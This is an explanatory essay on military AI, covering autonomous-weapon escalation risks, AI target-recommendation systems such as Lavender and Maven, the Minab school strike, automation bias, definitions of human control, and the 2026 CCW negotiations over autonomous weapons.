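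During the 2010 stock market crash, an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall. Regulators later added circuit breakers that halt trading in individual shares when prices move too quickly, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes similar safeguards for military AI. But no authority can make hostile navies stop at once, as an exchange can with its traders. A navy could program its boats to cease fire after three shots, but the enemy's boats might keep firing.

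The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) recommends a binding rule requiring autonomous weapons to switch themselves off if they lose radio contact with their controllers. The rule would prevent a stray weapon from hitting, for example, a nuclear missile launcher and making an accident look like the start of a larger attack. But it would also let an enemy with a good jammer disarm the whole fleet, so armies that buy autonomous weapons because of jamming are unlikely to accept it.

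A flash war might not go very far. Software may respond in milliseconds, but a missile takes minutes to cross a few hundred kilometres and a boat takes hours, so the loop is most dangerous when the two forces are already close together. The boats would also run out of ammunition. For the clash to become a war, leaders on at least one side would have to decide to send more forces, and they would have time to think. This is only partly reassuring, because they would be deciding after sailors had died, with an angry public and no clear account of who fired first.

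### Fear of losing quickly

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who later worked at the Pentagon, examined the same subject in "When Speed Kills" (2019). According to GovAI's introduction to his talk on the paper, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focused on how autonomous weapons can operate faster and can leave people with less control over choices in battle.

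Speed can be dangerous even if the machines make no mistakes. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz points out that fighting at machine speed can bring quicker victory or quicker defeat, and sees a potentially large risk to stability in a crisis. If leaders believe that the first hour will decide a war, waiting for better information becomes very dangerous. Each side may attack because it fears the other is about to. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he adds that this fear could push nuclear-armed states towards riskier arrangements for launching their weapons.

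Horowitz also gives reasons not to worry too much. Militaries want their systems to work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control. Leaders want to keep their freedom to choose when a conflict might escalate. These are good reasons to expect caution in peacetime, but they are weaker once a government thinks it is about to lose, because handing control to machines may then seem less risky than reacting slowly.

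### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, used a wargame to explore these questions. Players on opposing sides of a conventional conflict had crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. More surprisingly, players changed the autonomy settings to show resolve, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window so that the other driver has to swerve. This works only if the other driver sees it happen. A rival usually cannot see how a weapon's software is set, so a government could give up its chance to stop an attack without frightening anyone.

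Wong and her colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. An enemy can be fairly sure that attacking a base full of American soldiers will bring an American response, but attacking a base full of drones might bring only a complaint. This fits the evidence from 2019 that losing a machine makes restraint easier, but an enemy who expects restraint is harder to deter. However, the researchers found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones need not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. They expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. For example, software might register only a change of course when a captain turns his ship away to show that he doesn't want a fight.

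RAND called the work exploratory, and it can't show how likely any of this is. The outcome of one game with one group of players may depend on a few personalities, and there was no matching game without autonomous systems for comparison. The effects of machine speed also depend on what the game's designers assumed about the machines. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a stronger test requires designers to control the variables, run the game many times and test a specific hypothesis.

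The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, came closer to this in 2023. Its *Algorithmic Stability* describes a series of crisis simulations, designed as a randomised trial, that varied how much AI the rival power had. This had no observable effect on the players' strategy. In every version, players tended to combine several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic coercion. The result counts against the idea that AI by itself makes leaders reckless. But the trial examined how people plan when they are unsure of a rival's AI, and did not test whether two sides' weapons could start shooting before anyone had made a plan.

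A separate RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single technology can help cause deterrence to fail but is usually not the main cause. The risk is greatest when several technologies together make older problems worse. For the boats in the strait, the older problem is the crisis that brought two hostile navies there. Without that crisis, and with the fleets a hundred kilometres apart, the same sun glint would probably have led only to a maintenance report.

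### An incidents agreement for autonomous weapons

Horowitz's proposed remedy is based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their ships. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at its ships, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. It did not limit how many ships either side could have. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz judges that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

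His autonomous incidents agreement would encourage governments to share information about autonomous systems, especially those they deploy, and to notify each other when something goes wrong. The United States and China could build it on their existing talks about incidents at sea. In the strait, such an agreement might prevent the incident if the two navies had agreed to keep their boats apart. It could not interrupt the first twenty seconds once they began, but it might help the officers who have to decide what to do immediately afterward.

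Horowitz sees several difficulties with the agreement. Outsiders cannot observe how autonomous a system is, and a government would find it hard to convince an enemy that a software failure was an accident, since it would say the same after a deliberate attack. Sharing information could also reveal what a weapon can do or help a rival make its own weapons more reliable. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, which is a serious limitation for something meant to prevent wars, although the 1972 agreement also depended on habits that officers had formed before a crisis.

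Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a tabletop game that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution, in which experts considered safety rules for uncrewed aircraft and vessels. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused, or agreed and then broke them. This makes sense for some rules. If one side's boats keep their distance and avoid sudden movements towards the other's, the other side's software has less to misread, even if that side hasn't agreed to the rule. It would be much harder for one side to adopt a rule against returning fire if the other did not.

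Altmann and Sauer consider a tougher agreement, in which the leading powers would limit or forbid encounters between swarms and rule out nuclear weapons as targets. They doubt that any country with the weapons would give up so much, and prefer a general ban. To check compliance with a ban, they suggest that every relevant weapon carry a secure recorder for its sensor data and the commands exchanged with its operators. After an accident, a government could also use these records to show the other side why its boats had fired, but this would reveal its software's weaknesses to the navy best placed to exploit them.

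## AI that recommends targets and people who approve them

The boats in the strait were dangerous because software controlled their guns. The best-known uses of AI by Israel in Gaza and by the United States in Iran come earlier in the kill chain, where software suggests places and people to attack and officers decide whether to approve them.

### How software turns data into a list

AI systems that recommend targets use data that an army already collects. *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, lists the material that Israel's targeting staff combine: drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data, public sources, and the movements of individuals and groups.

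Suppose a phone that has called a known militant spends three nights at a farmhouse, and a drone films a utility truck parked outside. Neither record means much alone. The software links them because they concern the same place, then scores the farmhouse by how closely the combined record resembles those of places that analysts have already confirmed as command posts. Every place that scores above a threshold set by a person goes on a list, ranked by score or by what the commander most wants to destroy. The officer who opens the list sees the farmhouse marked, along with its score.

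The number measures how much the farmhouse resembles past targets. It may be high because militants meet there, or because a militant's mother lives there and he phones her every evening. To find out which, the officer has to go back to the calls and the video, which is the work the list was meant to save.

Rules on autonomous weapons do not cover AI that recommends targets, because a person decides on each attack. The U.S. Department of Defense also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" from Directive 3000.09, and a program that produces a list is not a weapon. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, concedes in *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* that Israel's two best-known systems are not autonomous weapons, although it objects strongly to both. A government could therefore sign a total ban on autonomous weapons and go on using AI-generated target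 lists, even if its officers approved every name without reading it.

The law of war, including the duty to verify targets, still applies to each strike. But it doesn't specify how an army should test its software or how long an officer should spend on each target, and states disagree about when an officer's approval counts as real control.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military created a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts to build a bank of targets before a war, so that it would not run short once fighting began. A system called Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other fixed targets to the directorate. The Belgian peace research institute GRIP (2025) reports that Gospel produced up to 100 targets a day, while human analysts used to find around 50 a year.

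Lavender marks people, rather than buildings, as targets (IEMed, 2025). The magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call revealed the system in April 2024. Their investigation, republished by Progressive Hub, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets.

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many suspicious characteristics they matched. Lavender's list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point. Fortune (2024) reports that its dataset included some civil defence workers, which could lead the system to treat a rescuer's habits as signs of militancy.

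The officers also said the army knew that about 10 per cent of the names were errors. Longreads (2024) quotes an officer who normally gave each target about "20 seconds", to make sure it was a man. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male ambulance driver or a man who had been given a militant's old phone. If the figures are right, a list of 37,000 names contained about 3,700 mistakes, and one officer working at that pace could have checked it all in 206 hours. According to The Conversation, a third system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when marked men went home, often to their families. A mistake about one man could therefore also kill his children.

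The army rejects much of this. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The army responds at greater length in IDF (2024) to media claims that Lavender and Gospel choose targets autonomously.

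The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. In both accounts, software combines intelligence and an officer approves the result. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the ethical and legal problem lies in what people do after the software makes a recommendation. Lavender could be useful as a specialised search engine if there were enough analysts to investigate each recommendation. But a database works as a kill list if officers treat it as one, and the officers told +972 that they had treated it that way.

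Six people described the same practice in detail, which is fairly good evidence that some units worked this way but weaker evidence about the whole army. Fortune could not verify the claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel seems to have used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the systems. The systems' data may also be poor. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza, including Gospel and Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

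### Maven in the war with Iran

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, Project Maven. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can now ask it for a list of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. The system identifies the unit best placed to attack each one and proposes a route and munitions. A commander can then pick a target and a strike package by clicking on a screen. After the attack, the system reviews the damage reports and produces a new list, all within minutes.

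Maven has used Anthropic's language model Claude for some of this work since late 2024, but the company later fell out with the Pentagon. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any purpose it considered lawful. OpenAI and other companies are taking Anthropic's place.

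The United States relied heavily on Maven in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and that people still made the final decisions about what to attack.

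### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has investigated but has not published its findings. In October, officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Public information about the strike therefore comes mostly from anonymous officials and commercial satellite images.

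Nearly every account of the Minab school strike starts with outdated American databases, which still listed the site as military. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2017 the two were walled off from each other and had separate entrances. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at US Central Command created the strike coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019, but the note never reached the main database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds, citing CNN, that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

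There is less evidence about AI. In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed "human error in wartime". A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also pointed to a probable intelligence error. Based on the early reporting, the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* judged Claude unlikely to have been the primary cause.

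In September, officials involved in the investigation gave a fuller account in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The site went into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and was among those Maven recommended for the first day. The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

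These accounts are compatible. The record was already wrong when it went into Maven, and officials now say that reliance on Maven helped the mistake go uncorrected. No published evidence shows that AI identified the school as a target by itself, or that the school would have escaped attack without AI. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also distinguishes an independent decision by AI from a human process that used it.

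Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) blames the combination of old intelligence and systems designed to act on it quickly, which left fewer chances to verify the target. Officials said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming attack also shortened the time for finalising targets. Preparing target lists took staff hours in earlier wars, but Maven condensed much of that work into minutes.

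The Pentagon had also weakened a check that did not depend on software. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several teams that work to prevent civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, and it is unclear whether they would have noticed the mistake.

UN investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". That judgement doesn't depend on how large a part Maven played, because the attacker has the duty to verify.

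### Why people accept a machine's answer

Staff who expected Maven to warn them may have made a mistake that psychologists have often produced in the laboratory. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students watch gauges and respond to events in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention, and others did not. The gauges were always right, but the aid was only usually right, and the students knew it could fail.

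When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When it gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges in front of them contradicted it. Psychologists call missing an event an error of omission and following a wrong instruction an error of commission. An officer reviewing a target list may make either error, by assuming that the record behind a name is sound because no warning has appeared, or by approving a wrong name because it is on the list.

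Mosier and her colleagues found similar errors among professional pilots, so experience does not remove the problem. An officer approving an air strike might still take more care than a student in a simulator, who has little at stake. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds, so accountability seems to help. An army could hold officers who approve targets accountable in the same way, but this would probably help less if it also judged them on how many targets they approved.

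In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a more military task, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could get advice from a human analyst or an AI system and change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. People who knew a little about AI were more prone to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Results also depended on how difficult the task was and whether participants were told that the adviser was highly competent.

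The participants were members of the public, so the results don't show how trained officers would behave, but they give armies reason to worry about short training courses. An officer who has spent a day learning what Maven can do may trust it more than a colleague who has never seen it does, but not know enough to recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

Two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show the danger of such trust in war. Both involved the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In March a Patriot's software classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. In April another Patriot misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According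 to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a commander had ordered only that the launchers be made ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. The designers had planned for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything on the crews' screens was friendly. Faulty electronic identification of friendly aircraft also contributed to the deaths, so automation bias alone does not explain them. Still, the Tornado's crew died with a human in the loop, and people who study nuclear early warning worry about the same kind of mistake in those systems.

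### A thousand targets a day

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets a day, of which 10 per cent are wrong. Officers spend 20 seconds on each, so the review takes about 5.6 hours, and they catch 30 per cent of the errors. A staff without the system proposes ten targets a day, of which 20 per cent are wrong. These numbers are invented, although the 10 per cent error rate and the 20 seconds match what officers said about Lavender.

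| | Fast system | Slower staff |
|---|---|---|
| Targets proposed per day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share that are wrong | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong targets proposed | 100 | 2 |
| Wrong targets caught in review | 30 | 0 in the worst case |
| Wrong targets approved | 70 | 2 at most |

If *N* is the number of targets proposed, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch, then

wrong targets approved = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

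If the officers reject no correct targets, they approve 970, of which about 7 per cent are wrong. A target that the slower staff approves could be almost three times as likely to be wrong, but the fast system still lets through at least 35 times as many wrong targets because it proposes a hundred times as many targets overall. To let through only two wrong targets a day, the officers would have to catch 98 of the 100 errors. If they still caught only 30 per cent, the software's error rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.3 per cent to achieve the same result.

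A longer list also makes the review worse. If the system proposed 2,000 targets and the same officers still had 5.6 hours, they would have ten seconds for each. The number of errors on the list would double, and the officers would presumably catch a smaller share of them. Reviewing each of the original 1,000 targets for half an hour would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 officers on eight-hour shifts.

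Even a long review would miss some errors. An officer who spent an hour on the main database's entry for Minab would still have read that the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility. To discover the school, the officer would have needed a recent satellite image or the analyst's note. So more time helps mainly if officers can use it to check sources other than the records behind the recommendation.

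### How the same software could spare civilians

The calculation depends on the army attacking every target its officers approve. If it wanted only ten strikes a day, its officers could spend the same 5.6 hours reviewing ten of the fast system's suggestions, or 33 minutes on each. On average, one of the ten would be wrong before review, compared with two for the slower staff.

The fast system also does better if winning the war takes a fixed number of attacks. The slower staff would need 100 days to propose 1,000 targets, and civilians would endure the war throughout. The staff might also approve as many as 200 wrong targets, compared with 70 for the fast system.

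Israel's military defends its tools along similar lines. In a statement quoted by NZ Herald, it said that compiling information more effectively makes targeting more accurate, and that the tools had "minimised collateral damage". An intelligence official said that an officer has to sign off on every recommendation. Better information could save lives. If software shows that a militant leaves his family's house at eight every morning, a commander can wait and attack him on the road. Staff who work slowly also make mistakes. An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians because of a misidentification.

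Software might have caught the error at Minab. Targeting experts hope for an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps, which could flag suspicious entries for a person to examine. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. Such checks are sensible and would have cost little compared with two Tomahawk missiles, but Palantir is trying to repair its reputation and has reason to publicise their successes.

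Whether civilians benefit depends on what commanders do with the time and information. In Iran, the time Maven saved went into meeting an order for a massive first day of attacks. A critic quoted by NZ Herald said that Israel appeared to have relaxed its limits on civilian casualties while AI was speeding up its attacks. The number of targets isn't necessarily fixed, since Maven can produce a new list after every round of damage reports. Neither army has published figures that would let outsiders compare civilian deaths per strike with and without the software, so although AI could spare civilians in the way its defenders describe, we don't know whether it has.

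### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026, during the Minab investigation, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets and did not announce the change. The document is unclassified but not public, and what is known about it comes from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a change from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and says automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war, whatever tools they use.

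The new chapter is probably closer to a forecast than an order. Five months earlier, a manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) had established a "futures chapter" for joint doctrine, and the passages on AI seem to fit that format. A Pentagon official who was asked about the doctrine said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official's statement describes present practice, so it doesn't contradict a plan to change that practice later.

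The AI's role depends on what the Pentagon means by "actions". If AI only starts a search or moves a drone to get a better picture, it is still supporting a person's decision. If it selects a target and starts an attack while an officer watches, it is part of an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop, and Directive 3000.09 applies. That directive may change. President Trump ordered an update in June, due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

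Moving from approval to monitoring would also lead to more attacks on wrong targets when officers run out of time. Suppose they review only 600 of the day's 1,000 targets and still catch 30 per cent of the errors among them. If every attack needs approval, they approve 42 wrong targets and the other 400 wait. If attacks go ahead unless somebody stops them, the army also attacks those 400, including about 40 that are wrong.

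## What human control requires and which rules states accept

An officer who approves a target every 20 seconds is in the loop but hardly controls the attack. In 2013 the British organisation Article 36 proposed the term "meaningful human control" for what she lacks, and diplomats in Geneva have argued about the phrase ever since. Almost every government accepts that people should keep some kind of control over weapons, but governments disagree about what that control consists of and whether a treaty should require it.

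### Reasons and responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the best-known account of such control, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander wants to destroy a truck because it carries soldiers, the weapon should not attack once the soldiers have got out and a family has got in. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or operates the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

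Neither condition requires a person to press a button before the weapon fires. Someone who does press one may still fail the tracing condition if they don't know how the software chose the target. A weapon could run unwatched for an hour and still be under meaningful control if it reliably held its fire whenever the reasons for attacking no longer applied. Both conditions come from a theory of free will in which people are responsible for their actions if those actions come from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

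A ship's gun that shoots down missiles does fairly well. The captain wants to fire when something is about to hit the ship, and at sea an object's speed and course usually show this. The captain also knows what the gun will shoot at. But the gun responds to speed and course, so it follows the captain's reasons only when they match those measurements. During an exercise in 1996, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American plane that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected safely. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire too early, while the plane was still within the gun's range. The crew's control therefore depended on someone knowing what the gun could not distinguish and keeping it switched off until the plane had passed.

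A drone that searches a town for enemy fighters does much worse. There may be reason to spare someone because he is surrendering, badly wounded, or a farmer with a rifle, but the drone's camera often can't detect any of these. Tracing is also doubtful, because the engineers have never seen the town and the commander may know little about the software beyond an error rate from a test range. An army could fix the tracing problem with training, but the drone would still fail to respond to the right reasons.

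The account doesn't settle whose reasons count. A robot that carried out a massacre exactly as a dictator wished would respond perfectly to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that only morally relevant reasons count, but governments disagree about which reasons those are. The tracking condition would also be hard to write into a treaty, because an inspector can't look at a drone and measure how well it responds to reasons.

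### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC's approach is easier to check. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended limits on what an autonomous weapon may target and on where, for how long and in what situations it may be used. It also recommends supervision by people who can step in and switch the weapon off.

| Limit | Defensive gun at sea | Drone searching a town for people |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Missiles, which are military by nature | People, whose status can change in seconds |
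| Area | A short distance around the ship | Whatever streets the drone can reach |
| Duration | While the crew expects an attack | Until the battery runs out, unless the commander sets a shorter time |
| Situation | Usually no civilians nearby | Civilians almost everywhere |

These limits work by reducing how many things the weapon might hit by mistake. Suppose 2,000 civilians are outdoors in the town and the software wrongly identifies one in 200 of them as a fighter. A drone that searches the whole town would mistake about ten civilians for targets. If the commander confines it to a street with 100 civilians, the chance that it mistakes at least one is still 39 per cent. Restricting it to tanks would help far more, since civilians rarely drive them. A tight limit on area or time therefore can't make up for a bad choice of target, which is one reason the ICRC wants to prohibit weapons that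 target people rather than only limit where and when they operate.

The limits apply before launch and only create the conditions for control. A commander could follow all of them without finding out what the weapon does.

### Judgment or control

The Pentagon avoids the word "control". Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". AP took this quotation from the Congressional Research Service.

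In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, American officials argued that manual control can make a weapon worse, since a missile that steers itself may hit its target more accurately than one steered by a tired operator. What matters, in their view, is that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. They also argued that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. A sailor supervising a gun that defends a ship against a salvo of missiles can't approve each shot, and the ship might be sunk if approval were required. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, described a similar standard in 2026. AP reported that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it".

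Supporters of "meaningful human control" reply that a government can call almost any level of judgment "appropriate", including a single decision made hours before the attack. That is true, but a government could stretch "meaningful" just as far. The larger difference is between "judgment" and "control". A commander can finish exercising judgment at launch, whereas someone who controls a weapon can presumably still affect what it does afterward. This matters most for the duty to cancel an attack when the situation changes. The choice of word makes little difference for the ship's gun, which fires within seconds at something the crew already expects. "Control" is the better word for a drone that searches a town for half an hour, because a lot can change in that time.

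### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, but it requires senior officials to approve most of them twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the military fields the weapon, the same officials must agree again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

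At the first review, officials check that the design allows for appropriate human judgment and that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. A weapon that can't do so must stop or request further instructions from the operator. Officials also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, developers must have shown that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that operators can understand its controls.

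A gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles can skip both reviews if an operator supervises it, but the drone in the town could not. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need, although the lawyers must still examine the weapon.

This is a serious procedure, and few governments have published anything as detailed. Its main weakness is that everyone involved works for the department that wants the weapon, and outsiders rarely learn what they decide. The department can also rewrite the procedure. Brianna Rosen, who directs Oxford's programme for cyber and technology policy, notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the directive is internal policy rather than statute.

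President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive to take account of AI's rapidly evolving capabilities. AP quotes its aim as AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This requirement differs from human judgment, because a drone could obey every order, and so respect the chain of command, even though nobody had thought carefully about whom it might kill. The new directive could contain both requirements. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

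The deadline for the update passed in early September. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new text since, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one.

### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

Most governments that want a treaty support one that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC's version, as reported by the Turkish outlet Anews, would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people, and would restrict how states develop and use the rest. It would therefore ban the drone in the town but let navies keep the ship's gun within those limits.

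Some governments would prohibit only weapons that can't comply with international humanitarian law. Such a ban would add little, because those weapons are already unlawful. It also wouldn't settle whether the drone is banned, since its owner would claim that it can comply.

The CCW's expert group finished its report early on 5 September 2026, after three years of work. Human Rights Watch welcomed some of it, including restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law and a statement that compliance requires human control and judgment. Campaigners call for "meaningful human control" and the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment"; the statement uses both nouns but omits "meaningful" and "appropriate".

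But Russia, the United States and some other states also insisted on cuts to widely supported provisions. The final version does not mention design and development, and a rule about use applies only once an army has the weapon. It now covers only humanitarian law rather than all of international law, so it excludes human rights law, which governs most police operations. The group also removed ethical considerations, the part of the text closest to the dignity argument.

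The group also dropped the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". The ICRC would ban unpredictable weapons, and it is hard to hold anyone responsible for an attack that investigators can't trace. An attacker must still be able to aim at a military target, so removing the words doesn't permit unreliable weapons. But a state whose weapon behaves unpredictably can now say that the group considered a specific rule against this and dropped it.

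### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's parties met again from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating new rules. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relies partly on The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, even though Ukraine depends heavily on drones.

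Russia opposed the proposal most actively, and the United States also refused to support binding rules. Because the parties decide by consensus, either could stop it. Løvold followed the changes to the text, which delegates worked on behind closed doors:

- By Thursday evening the main commitments were all in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
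- On Friday afternoon the proposal became a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what that was.
- During the night it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts.
- At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

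Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account comes from corridor conversations. Delegates told one another that the Russian ambassador had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. That may be true, or it may have been an excuse to refuse. But his account of the final wording matches other reports. Supporters of a treaty evidently conceded one phrase after another because they preferred a weak mandate to none.

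A UN mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can lead to a treaty. In 2019 Russia sponsored the resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted that convention five years later. That committee's mandate specified a convention, whereas the CCW group has to produce "an instrument", which could be a treaty or a nonbinding declaration. According to Anews, the group will recommend what form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Russia or the United States can block that recommendation too.

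Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The mandate does not rule one out, but the states that removed the word "negotiate" have given no sign that they will accept a treaty in 2028.

Counts of states that want a treaty vary because they measure different things. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76 that supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties. LB.ua puts the number in favour of a treaty at more than 100. The ICRC cites 163 states that voted in October for a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for an instrument. Voting for a resolution commits a government to very little, so 70 is probably the best guide to how many CCW parties would push for talks.

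### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States have argued for years that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, listed Britain, India and Israel alongside them among the opponents of a ban when earlier talks failed. They argue that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon. In their view, using a weapon that can't meet these rules is already a breach, if not a crime, and there is no humanitarian reason to ban one that can. They add that a treaty written now might prohibit a future weapon that would spare more civilians than artillery does.

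Nobody at the Geneva talks seriously disputes that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The Minab school strike supports opponents of a new treaty up to a point, because the duty to verify the target was already clear and another treaty would not have corrected the outdated database.

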